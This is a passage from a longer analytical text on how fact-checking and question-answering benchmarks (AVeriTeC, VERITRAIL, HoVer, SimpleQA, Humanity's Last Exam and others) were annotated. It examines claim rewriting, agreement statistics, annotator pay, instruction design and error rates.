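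Real claims are harder to use than invented ones because they can leave out necessary context. For example, "unemployment is rising" doesn't specify a country or year. The claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks is hard to investigate without knowing the argument behind it, that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. Earlier datasets built from fact-checks often lacked such context, and some included evidence that appeared after the claim was made. To avoid these problems, the AVeriTeC team divided the work into phases and gave each claim to a different annotator in each phase.

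### Rewriting a claim to stand alone

The team started with 8,000 articles and removed 537 duplicates and 802 that were no longer online or were behind a paywall. The first annotator found the claim in an article, copied the fact-checker's verdict as closely as possible, and recorded who had made the claim and when. She then went through a checklist and changed the wording only if a reader couldn't otherwise understand or investigate the claim, leaving it unchanged when in doubt.

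| Problem | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear pronoun | We have 21 million unemployed young men and women. | Nigeria has 21 million unemployed young men and women. |
| Missing subject | Abolish all charter schools | Joe Biden wants to abolish all charter schools. |
| Question | Did a Teamsters strike hinder aid efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria? | A Teamsters strike hindered aid efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. |
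| Too vague | Towns, cities, and states throughout the U.S. are being hurt by Amazon. | (…) are losing state tax revenue because of Amazon. |

The last change narrows the claim, since Amazon could hurt a town without reducing tax revenue. But annotators could use a narrower version only if the fact-checker had investigated it, so they weren't deciding for themselves what the speaker meant.

Added context can also change what needs checking. One annotator rewrote a claim about Nigeria's capital spending to say that Peter Obi, a vice-presidential candidate, had stated the figures. That version would be true even if the figures were wrong, and the guidelines include it as an example of what the next annotator should correct.

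AVeriTeC dropped predictions, opinions, claims about images or recordings, and claims that the fact-checker had settled only by citing an earlier fact-check. Unlike FEVEROUS, it allowed claims about contemporary politics. The worked example in the guidelines is "Biden lead disappears in NV, AZ, GA, PA on 11 November 2020." With the date, a checker knows which stage of the vote count to look at. Annotators were supposed to split claims with separable parts, so this one could have been split into four, one for each state, but it stayed whole.

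### Questions and answers as evidence

The second annotator read the claim and the article, then wrote questions whose answers would let someone reach a verdict without the article. For the Biden claim, she asked which media organisations projected he would win each state. Nine organisations projected a win in Nevada and Pennsylvania, two in Arizona and none in Georgia. The verdict was "refuted".

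Each answer needed a source, preferably one the article linked to. Annotators couldn't cite the fact-check itself or simply ask whether the claim was true. Claims have 2.6 questions on average, and annotators couldn't find an answer to about 4% of the questions.

A third annotator saw the claim, its date and speaker, and the questions and answers, but not the article or the earlier verdict. She couldn't search the web. She could assume common knowledge, such as that Canada is a country, but not more specific facts, such as its rank by size. She chose a verdict and justified it in writing. The justification for the Biden claim was that many media organisations expected him to win in Nevada, Arizona and Pennsylvania, so his lead had not disappeared.

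That reasoning leaves out Georgia, but the verdict still holds because a lead in any one of the four states makes the claim false. If the first annotator had split the claim, however, there would have been no evidence against the Georgia part. Projections are also indirect evidence, since they concern the final result and the claim is about the count on one day.

If the second and third annotators chose different verdicts, two new people repeated their phases. This happened for about 27% of the claims in the finished dataset. If the new pair also disagreed, the team dropped the claim. The last annotator could also mark a claim as too vague, for example "Ohio is the best state". The blind check can expose missing or unconvincing evidence, but not one-sided evidence, because the third annotator can't look for what the second left out.

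Like FEVEROUS, AVeriTeC lets annotators refute "Shakira is Canadian", but it also lets them document why missing evidence counts against a claim. To check a false claim that India's central bank had announced a ban on 2,000-rupee notes, one annotator first asked where the bank announces currency changes, then looked for the announcement there. The guidelines treat the claim that Kenya had imposed its "first-ever nationwide curfew since independence" differently. If annotators find no earlier curfew, the verdict remains "not enough evidence", because records of one might not be online.

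To measure agreement, a second group repeated the work on 100 claims, starting from the questions. Randolph's kappa was 0.619, which means that the two groups gave the same verdict for about 71% of the claims. This measure puts chance agreement at one in four because there are four possible verdicts, regardless of how common each one is. Fleiss's kappa, which accounts for the large share of refuted claims, was 0.503. For FEVER and FEVEROUS, the equivalent estimate of agreement was about 80%. AVeriTeC's annotators had one more verdict to choose from and the whole web to search, but their sample contained only claims that had already passed the check for disagreement.

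The two groups often asked different questions to reach a verdict. To compare South Africa's alcohol consumption with other countries', one annotator asked for its rank in Africa and another for its average consumption per person. On an automatic measure of similar wording, the groups' questions and answers scored 0.22 on average. A model's evidence must score at least 0.25 to count, so many human annotators would have fallen below the threshold used for models.

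### True but misleading

AVeriTeC adds a verdict that FEVEROUS didn't cover, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It applies when sources disagree or when a claim is technically true but leaves out something important. The guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only ever run unopposed. Between 6% and 8% of claims in each part of the original dataset have this verdict.

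*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a claim made by the US politician Morgan Griffith in November 2020 that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators considered the claim cherry-picked, but "supported" would also have been reasonable, because even if all greenhouse emissions had risen by 3.4%, they would have stayed about 9% below the 2007 level.

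Models did badly on conflicting or cherry-picked claims. The winner of the 2024 competition scored 0.19 on them, compared with 0.73 on refuted claims. Many teams ignored the rarer verdicts, which lowered their scores only a little because about two-thirds of the test claims were refuted. Journalists mostly choose false or misleading claims to check, and the imbalance remained even though the AVeriTeC team included every claim that fact-checkers had marked true in the period it covered. In the sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, always answering "refuted" would score 66%.

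It isn't clear whether the wording of these real claims also gives away their verdicts. In *AVeriTeC*, a model given no evidence had an average F1 score of 0.17 across the four verdicts. Always answering "refuted" would score about 0.19, so the model was too weak to answer the question.

### Keeping out later evidence

A model that can search the whole web may find the fact-check of a claim. AVeriTeC's annotators therefore used a search tool that showed only pages dated before the claim. If they knew only the month of a claim, they recorded the first day of that month.

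Some later evidence still got through because Google's estimates of publication dates are sometimes wrong, and because annotators who couldn't find a claim's date used the date of the fact-check, which might be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. For about 30% of the claims, journalists had consulted experts or people involved in the story, but the restriction also prevented annotators from citing the articles that reported what those people said.

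For the 2024 competition, Schlichtkrull and colleagues added 1,215 test claims and gave competitors a store of web pages for each claim. Because of a date-format error, the stores for some of the new claims contained pages published after the claims, including fact-checks. Systems scored 0.30 on average on the new claims and 0.27 on the old ones. One team that searched Google instead of using the store also did slightly better on the new claims, so the error may not explain the whole difference. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

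### When annotators doubt their own labels

AVeriTeC discarded claims on which annotators couldn't agree. In *VERITRAIL*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) kept such claims and recorded annotators' doubts. They extracted 560 claims from a language model's answers to questions about the news. Four Upwork freelancers, paid $15 to $20 an hour, and one of the researchers compared the claims with news articles. The freelancers had passed a screening test of 42 claims. They could mark any label as uncertain, and were told in the instructions that they wouldn't be penalised for it.

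Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson compare this with AmbiFC, an earlier dataset in which alpha was 0.55 for the more certain cases and 0.21 for the less certain.

Requesters can therefore find many contentious claims by adding one column to a spreadsheet. It is less clear what the column measures, because the instructions told annotators to use it if they weren't sure how to interpret a claim or whether the evidence was strong enough. Incomprehensible wording was rarely the problem, since only 1.6% of the labels were "I don't understand the claim". When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they found some plain mistakes and some reasonable differences in interpretation.

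The same people also supplied the doubts and the labels. The result shows they could often tell when they were likely to disagree, but ambiguity may depend on the reader as well as the claim. A stronger test would use one group's doubts to predict disagreement in another group. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest publishing the spread of annotators' answers alongside the single label, which would let a benchmark keep ambiguous claims without presenting them as having one clear answer.

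*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* had asked annotators a different question about uncertainty, which was whether they thought evidence existed. For its dataset, BEAR-FACT, two annotators searched the medical database PubMed for evidence on 1,448 claims from tweets. If three minutes of refining the search produced nothing, they labelled the claim unverifiable, as they did for 31% of the claims. They were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of these, so the label partly reflected the time limit. They were confident that no evidence existed for about a quarter, and they couldn't tell for the rest.

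Evidence was especially hard to find for negative claims, such as claims that one thing does not cause another. Unverifiable claims also tended to use general terms, such as "inappropriate cleaning methods". The researchers trained a model to predict from the wording alone whether a claim was verifiable. Its F1 score was 0.82 for verifiable claims and 0.27 for unverifiable ones. About 70% of the claims were verifiable, so always answering "verifiable" would also score about 0.82 for verifiable claims, although the researchers call the model's 0.82 reliable. The model found only 18% of the unverifiable claims, too few to warn annotators which ones need more time.

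### What €40,835 paid for

The AVeriTeC team spent €40,835 on annotators, or €8.94 for each claim in the finished dataset. The minimum estimate for FEVEROUS was about 50 cents per claim, but each of those claims took two people roughly five minutes in all. An AVeriTeC claim needed at least three people, and the total presumably also covers work on claims that the team later dropped. The paper gives no working times. If the work averaged half an hour per finished claim, the team spent about €18 an hour, and if it averaged an hour, about €9. The annotators would have received less if Appen took its fee from the same sum.

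The paper links to Appen's *Guide to Fair Pay* as evidence of fair pay. But the guide covers jobs on Appen's annotation platform, and AVeriTeC's 25 annotators worked on a platform the research team had built, so the link doesn't show how Appen set their pay. Appen also didn't tell the team where the annotators lived, so the team couldn't have compared their pay with a local minimum wage.

### How later datasets hired

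A donation from Google paid for the annotation of the new test claims in 2024. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave 34 candidates two rounds of ten trial items for each phase and kept 12. Candidates had to write at least two questions with answers for each claim and get more than half the verdicts right. The second requirement was weak. If the trial had the same mix of verdicts as the new test set, anyone who always chose "refuted" would have met it.

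Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the same phases in *AVerImaTeC* for 1,297 claims that combine text and images. They hired 20 annotators through Appen, 14 in the United States and six in the United Kingdom, and cited the same guide to fair pay. This time readers can tell which countries' minimum wages applied, but the paper doesn't report what the annotation cost or what anyone earned.

The team dropped about 7% of the claims because of unresolved disagreements. Randolph's kappa rose to 0.742, from 0.619 in AVeriTeC, but Fleiss's kappa fell from 0.503 to 0.450. Fact-checkers had refuted most of the claims about images, and 95% of the training claims are labelled as refuted, so more of the agreement could be due to chance.

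*VeriTaS* (2026) first relied on 12 people with at least graduate-level education in computer science, who were unpaid apart from a raffle of two small presents. The team then recruited 46 people on Prolific, of whom 24 passed the screening by watching a tutorial and answering all ten questions correctly. Their work included checking that each claim was unambiguous and didn't hint at its verdict.

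*Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) paid three annotators 20,000 rupees each to clean fact-checked statements from PolitiFact. Each statement took 20 to 25 minutes, and the job took about three months. The pay would come to about 154 rupees an hour for an annotator who worked ten hours a week, or about 38 for one who worked full time.

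## Piecework on open platforms: what pay and instructions change

A requester who posts tasks on a platform rarely meets the annotators. She can't train them as FEVER's team did, so she depends mainly on what she pays per task and the instructions she provides.

Four research teams that recruited annotators on open platforms set pay differently. *HoVer* recruited workers through Appen's crowd platform for claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. *ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) had Mechanical Turk workers write claims about charts. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) hired freelancers on Upwork to break political claims into yes-no questions. *CROSSNEWS-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) had Toloka annotators compare pairs of news articles in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian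 and English.

| Project | Item | Pay per item | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoVer* | A claim written, extended or labelled | 12 cents on average, up to 40 cents for extending a claim | $7.25 at 60 items an hour (18 an hour at 40 cents) |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Two claims about a chart, with explanations | Not given | "Above the minimum wage" |
| Chen and colleagues | A claim broken into questions | $1.75 | About $30, by the team's estimate |
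| Dementieva and colleagues | Two articles compared | 26 cents | $1.72 at the average speed |

### Sixty tasks an hour

HoVer paid its annotators, most of them native English speakers from the UK, the US and Canada, an average of 12 cents a task. At that rate, an annotator had to finish a task every minute to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A minute may have been enough for labelling, because HoVer supplied the evidence. FEVEROUS's checkers had to search for it and took 165 seconds per claim. At that speed, HoVer's average pay would come to $2.62 an hour.

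Extending a claim took longer. The annotator chose an article from a list, found a sentence in it about someone or something named in the claim, and replaced the name with a description. For example, "Patrick Carpentier" became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". At the top rate of 40 cents a claim, an annotator had to finish each one in 3 minutes and 19 seconds to earn $7.25 an hour.

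Labellers first had to score 80% on a quiz. The team then mixed test questions into the real work, removed anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 82%, and had other people redo all of that person's labels. Labellers therefore had to work fast enough to make the pay worthwhile without making so many mistakes that they were removed.

### Screening for vague words and negation

Each ChartCheck writer produced one claim that the chart supported and one that it refuted, and explained both. Software then rejected duplicates, claims that were too short or too long, and claims containing words such as "perhaps", "maybe" or "occasionally", though a list of banned words can't catch every stock phrase a writer might use instead. The software also rejected refuted claims that merely negated the supported one. FEVER had only tried to discourage plain negation, by highlighting the word "not".

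If this kind of screening blocks a claim before the writer submits it, she only has to rewrite a sentence, but if it rejects the finished task, she can lose the fee and have her approval rate fall. ChartCheck required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95%, so rejections on earlier jobs could have kept people out.

The researchers also read one randomly chosen claim and explanation from each submission before accepting it. They based the pay on the time workers spent on pilot tasks, but the phrase "above the minimum wage" is no more informative than the similar sentence in the FEVEROUS paper.

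### Paying for the trial

Chen and colleagues paid applicants $35 to annotate 15 trial claims. That is $2.33 a claim, more than the $1.75 they paid for the real work. Beginners are slower, so a higher trial rate makes sense. The researchers commented on each applicant's work and hired eight of the 14 applicants. If all 14 finished the trial, it cost $490. Two annotations for each of the dataset's 1,200 claims would have cost about $4,200.

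The estimate of $30 an hour implies three and a half minutes per claim. In that time, an annotator read the claim and a fact-checker's paragraph about it, wrote an average of 2.7 questions, answered them, and marked the text that each came from. Someone who needed seven minutes would have earned $15 an hour, still twice the federal minimum wage. The freelancers did one or two batches of 100 claims a week and could talk to the researchers throughout. The paper thanks its annotators by name.

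### A rate based on Ukraine's minimum wage

Dementieva and colleagues based their rates on Ukraine's minimum wage, which was $1.12 an hour at the time. They paid 20 cents for each accepted comparison and later added a 6-cent bonus. A comparison took 9.06 minutes on average, so accepted work paid $1.32 an hour without the bonus and $1.72 with it. With the bonus, an annotator earned less than the minimum wage for accepted work only if she took more than about 14 minutes per comparison.

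Three people compared each pair of articles, and the project could reject answers that differed from the majority's. An annotator whose answer differed but whose written comments followed the instructions still received 15 cents, or about 99 cents an hour at the average speed. That is less than the minimum wage, but a rejected answer on Mechanical Turk paid nothing.

The budget lists $250.04 for accepted comparisons at 20 cents each and $129.95 for rejected ones at 15 cents, or about 1,250 and 870 payments. About two in five of the comparisons the team paid for were therefore rejected, and these represented some 130 hours of work. The counts are approximate because the budget items add up to $483.47, while the published total is $464.16.

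Annotators appealed fewer than 10% of rejections, which the team considered evidence that its quality control worked. But someone who had already received 15 cents stood to gain only about 11 more, so many people may have decided that an appeal wasn't worth the time. A language model, Command-R, had judged the written comments. The published figures don't show how reliable it was, because they give a true positive rate of 96% and a false negative rate of 75%, and these two rates must add up to 100%.

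Annotators rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for pay, task design and the organisers' responsiveness. The exam was paid but the training was not, so counting training time, they earned less per hour than the rates above. The team chose annotators by language. Anyone who compared the Polish articles while living in Warsaw would have had Polish living costs but a rate based on Ukraine's minimum wage.

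Even with these deductions, the rate isn't unusual for an open platform. The median worker in Hara and colleagues' Mechanical Turk records earned about $2 an hour, and many of the workers in those records lived in the United States, where the money bought much less.

### Does higher pay improve the work?

None of the four projects varied its pay, so their results can't show whether higher pay would have improved the data. Researchers have tested the effect of pay in experiments on simpler tasks.

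Mason and Watts (2009) varied what Mechanical Turk workers earned for jobs such as putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. Workers who had to complete a quota to get paid did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

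Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve quality. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread it for a base rate of 50 cents. After accepting the job, a third of the workers learned they would get a $1 bonus if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, a third learned they would get an extra $1 regardless, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

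Under the platform's normal terms, each kind of extra payment led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without one. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 and 0.036). The conditional bonus cost less because the researchers didn't have to pay it to everyone.

Half of the workers in each group were also promised that they would be paid if they found a single mistake. Among those with no bonus, this promise reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Ho and colleagues concluded that ordinary pay on the platform already works like a bonus for quality, because workers fear that a requester will reject poor work. That would explain why a higher flat rate helped, since workers had more to lose. But the promise may also have led workers to think the requester expected them to find only one mistake.

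The same idea could explain the earlier result. If a task is easy, or the instructions make clear what is acceptable, workers have less reason to do extra work to avoid rejection. Ho and colleagues also tested four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better. A requester can run a pilot to check whether this is true of their task before deciding whether to offer a bonus.

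*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues suggest that even the smallest bonus in that research, 4 cents on top of a base payment of 1 cent, may have been enough to get workers' best efforts. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their work improved if the second bonus was higher than the first and got worse if it was lower. A requester who starts with a generous bonus and then cuts it could therefore get worse work than one who offered the lower bonus from the start.

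These experiments are more relevant to checking claims than to writing them. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved quality all had objective ways to judge the answers. A requester can compare a checker's evidence with an expert's, and a checker who searches for longer will probably find more evidence. There is no correct answer to compare a new claim with, so a bonus for writers has to depend on someone's opinion of the claim, or on something easy to count that may have little to do with quality.

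### Clear rules against a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. One group received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another received detailed rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. A third received incomplete rules that mentioned doorsteps and ramps but left out the height limit and the handrail requirement. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus.

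| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| All groups, no bonus | 78.2% |
| All groups, with bonus | 80.1% |

Detailed rules added about 13 percentage points and the bonus about two, after adjusting for age, education and experience. Workers with the detailed rules took 15% longer per photograph than those with the general standard, and the bonus made people 27% slower. People with detailed rules also reported trouble with fewer photographs, 14 on average compared with 18.

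The comparison favours the rules, because one of the researchers had used them to create the answer key. A worker with only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, but her answer would not match the key. Part of the 13 points therefore comes from workers knowing the researchers' definition, not from looking more carefully. The result is still useful to requesters, since annotators can't apply a definition they haven't seen. The incomplete rules probably helped so little because they left out the details that decided the difficult cases.

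Unclear instructions also made the bonus harder to earn. Laux and colleagues picked ten of each worker's answers at random and paid the £3 if at least eight were correct. If each answer has the same chance of being right, someone with 74.9% accuracy would earn the bonus about 52% of the time, and someone with 85.6% accuracy about 84% of the time. Workers given vague instructions would therefore earn less because of how the requester had described the task.

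It's unclear how large the bonus was relative to the basic pay. The paper describes £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, but workers were told it was an hourly rate. The labelling took 4.68 minutes on average, which would earn 35p at £4.50 an hour. The bonus was two-thirds of the basic pay if £4.50 covered the whole study, or more than eight times the basic pay if it was an hourly rate.

### Finding the ambiguous cases first

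Laux and colleagues could take most of their rules from German building codes. Requesters usually have to write their own, and they may not notice that an instruction is unclear until annotators disagree. For *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease asked workers to look for unclear instructions before any labelling began.

In the first stage, Mechanical Turk workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and searched the web for pictures that would be hard to label. They gave each picture a short name, such as "toy dog". The requester then decided how to label some of the pictures and added those decisions to the instructions. Finally, other workers labelled the real images.

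One worker submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", which puzzled the researchers until they learned that the term also refers to small breeds. Another sent a photograph of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 of 15 submissions were valid examples of ambiguity, compared with nine of 15 when they worked alone. However, only five of the submissions made with others' examples visible, and four of those made alone, were both new and likely to be useful.

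To test the instructions, Pradhan and colleagues used three questions, about dogs, "fake dogs" and "toy dogs", and gave each question two possible meanings. Averaging their results across the six tasks gives:

| Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 72% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78% |
| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 86% |
| Names of ambiguous cases | 89% |
| Pictures and names | 89% |

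The names probably worked well because a name like "robot dog" covers a whole category, while a picture shows a single robot. Workers could also apply a decision to related cases. In one task, after learning that robot dogs didn't count, they correctly excluded stuffed toys, which the instructions had not mentioned.

Only nine workers per task used each version of the instructions, and each worker labelled ten images, so small differences between the rows mean little. The larger gains make sense because random examples often tell workers things they already know, such as that an aeroplane isn't a dog.

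Having more people label each image would not have solved the problem. In two of the six tasks, most of the nine workers chose the wrong label for the ambiguous images, even with random examples in the instructions. People who check claims can also share a mistake, as with "Shakira is Canadian". Searching beforehand could have found some of the hard cases that FEVER's annotators had to settle during the work, although an odd picture of a dog is easier to search for than a claim that two people will read differently.

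### Examples that writers copy

Examples help labellers by leading them all to the same answer. This can be harmful when people write claims or questions, because the requester wants many different sentences.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the instructions for 14 language benchmarks with the items workers then wrote. On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern of words, and 61% of the finished items followed it too. In Quoref, which tests whether models can tell whom or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples in the instructions used "What is the name" or a close variant, as did about 59% of the questions workers wrote. DROP was meant to test numerical reasoning in general, but most of its questions asked for a number of field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns.

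Workers can share a pattern without copying it from the instructions, since people asking about the length of an event will often begin with "How long" anyway. To separate copying from the effect of the task itself, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples.

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" (duration of events) | 68% | 38% |
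| "What is the name" (references in a text) | 32% | 8% |

The students evidently copied the examples, but they might have written more than half of the "How long" questions anyway. With so few students, all trained in language research, the percentages are only a rough guide to what paid workers would do.

Repetition can hide a model's weaknesses. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the main pattern, the score on DROP was 75.7 for test questions with the pattern and 31.8 for the others. Training on the full dataset, which included other kinds of question, removed that gap. On the six other datasets they tested, after full training, the smaller version of the T5 model still averaged about 53 on questions with the pattern and 48 on those without it. The larger version averaged about 55 and 53.

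Adding more examples didn't reliably help, since some of the datasets in which workers repeated the pattern most had long lists of examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each writer a different random selection from a varied and growing pool. This would also suit claim datasets, whose guidelines have tended to show every writer the same few sentences. FEVER, for example, illustrated all six of its mutations with Barack Obama's visit to the UK. Varied examples would still have to follow the same rules, or writers would produce claims that checkers couldn't label consistently.

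### Explanations, feedback and harder questions

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues tested ways to get better writing without dictating its form. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. The researchers aimed to pay at least $15 an hour in all four.

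Workers in the basic version only wrote questions. A second group also had to explain the reasoning behind each answer and what made the question difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three small rounds of writing. After each round, the best 80% received feedback and could continue. Experts graded one group's work throughout, while in the other group the best workers took over the grading after the first round.

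The researchers then measured how far RoBERTa's accuracy fell below people's on questions where all the human annotators agreed on the answer. This restriction matters because a confusing question is also hard for a model. To test for artifacts, they hid the question and had RoBERTa pick one of the four answers using only the answers and the passage. Guessing would score 25%.

| Procedure | Cost per question | RoBERTa's gap to people | Accuracy without the question |
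|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 69.9% |
| With explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 57.9% |
| Feedback from workers | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 57.7% |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 52.0% |

Questions written with expert feedback were the hardest and contained the fewest clues to the answer. Requiring explanations didn't make the questions harder, and about 48 of the 100 explanations that the researchers read were copies or near-copies of others. A typical explanation was that "good and deep knowledge" was needed. Still, the questions written with explanations contained fewer clues than the basic ones, so the requirement may have helped somewhat.

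Feedback from other workers was less effective, probably because they disagreed about what was good. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for their grades and 0.65 for the experts'. It also cost more, since the team had to pay the graders. Including the experts' own time would raise the $3.76 cost to $4.23.

Most of the extra cost was for training. After training, each question cost $1.75, the same as in the basic version. Training added $2.01 per question for about 1,600 questions, but would have added about 32 cents if the same group had written 10,000. The workers who reached the final round received about $120 for an estimated six or seven hours of training.

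The experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and selection. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, only 20% reached the final round, and they may have been better writers from the start. FEVEROUS's calibration has the same problem. The gaps between people and models are also out of date, because current models are much stronger than RoBERTa. The comparison between procedures has aged better, especially for artifacts, which come from the writers, not the model.

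### Writing with a language model

HoVer used the language model BERT to suggest new words for altering claims, because people kept choosing from a small set of replacements. Three annotators checked that each altered claim was logical and grammatical. Only 500 of these claims remained after checking and labelling.

Annotators can now use much better models without telling the requester, and a piece rate gives them a strong reason to. At $1.75 a claim, an annotator who cuts her time per claim from three and a half minutes to one raises her pay from $30 an hour to $105. ChartCheck's software might not detect this, because it checked for banned words, duplicates, unsuitable lengths and less than five seconds spent on a chart. A current model can easily follow rules about wording and length. It can also write a different, fluent explanation for every item, so a requester could no longer spot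 careless work by the copied and ungrammatical explanations that Nangia and colleagues found.

Claims written this way might be clearer and contain fewer spelling mistakes. But if many annotators use the same model with similar prompts, patterns in its writing could spread through the dataset, much as the wording of examples does. A claim-only baseline would detect patterns that differ between supported and refuted claims, for instance if writers used a model mainly for the false ones. It would miss patterns that appeared equally in both, even if they made the dataset less varied.

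## Expert-written questions: SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Many benchmarks ask a model to answer questions instead of judging claims, and those questions need to be just as unambiguous. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, writers had to ask "which city" or "which company", much as FEVEROUS's writers had to state the scope of a claim. If a question lacks that detail, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer that the writer didn't have in mind.

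### SimpleQA: one answer, found twice

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the other rules for the writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. The answer could not change over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Writers couldn't just add "as of 2023", which the team considered contrived. Writers also had to link to a web page that supported the answer, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage. The writer then read four responses from OpenAI's models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong.

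ChatGPT checked the questions for rule violations, such as a missing unit of measurement, and the team sent faulty ones back to their writers. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The second trainer also judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer said no to either point. The team also required the two trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites.

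To estimate how many errors remained, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions. ChatGPT marked 56 of those answers wrong, and the researchers went through them by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT graded a correct answer as wrong | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted her own source | 6 |
| The question or its answer key was faulty | 28 |

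Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate at about 3%. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon left the Naval Reserve. One asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce that took place in both 2014 and 2015.

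The check could only catch errors that led the third trainer to a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so three people could easily have copied the same mistake from the same article. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 3%.

### What Google removed

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut the dataset to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They did the work themselves.

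| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Close in meaning to another question | 224 | 2,871 |
| Close in wording to another question | 207 | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts AI companies' use of its site | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions with that type of answer or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources gave different answers | 101 | 1,117 |
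| Sources differed by more than 5% on a number | 44 | 1,073 |
| All the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Half of the removals were for repetition. SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and others about which episode of *South Park* contained a given scene. Haas and colleagues suspect that many similar questions came from the same person and blame "misaligned incentives", though outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI's release doesn't identify the writers. The explanation is plausible because a question about when Motavita was founded has one permanent answer and an easily found source, and a model has a good chance of getting it wrong. A writer who discovers this can quickly write the same question about another municipality. Each question satisfies OpenAI's rules, which applied to questions individually and so couldn't prevent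 repetition.

Of the 3,326 questions Google removed, it removed 145 for unclear or disputed answers. These were 12% of the questions that reached that stage, four times the error rate OpenAI had estimated. Google may have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI. Its earlier steps could also have raised the error rate, because when several questions were similar, the team preferred to keep one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and models are especially likely to "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong.

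Haas and colleagues also corrected some questions instead of removing them. They replaced dead or irrelevant links, one of which led to a digital collectible, and fixed answer keys that gave a full date when the question asked only for the month and year. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, any figure from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct.

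These changes made the benchmark easier. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 between the start of the checks for conflicting sources and the addition of the ranges. The team then removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. This kept the benchmark difficult, but any faulty questions the team had missed now made up a slightly larger share of those that remained.

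### Humanity's Last Exam: rules and review

SimpleQA's second trainer could check an answer by looking it up. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI wanted questions that a quick search would not answer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics.

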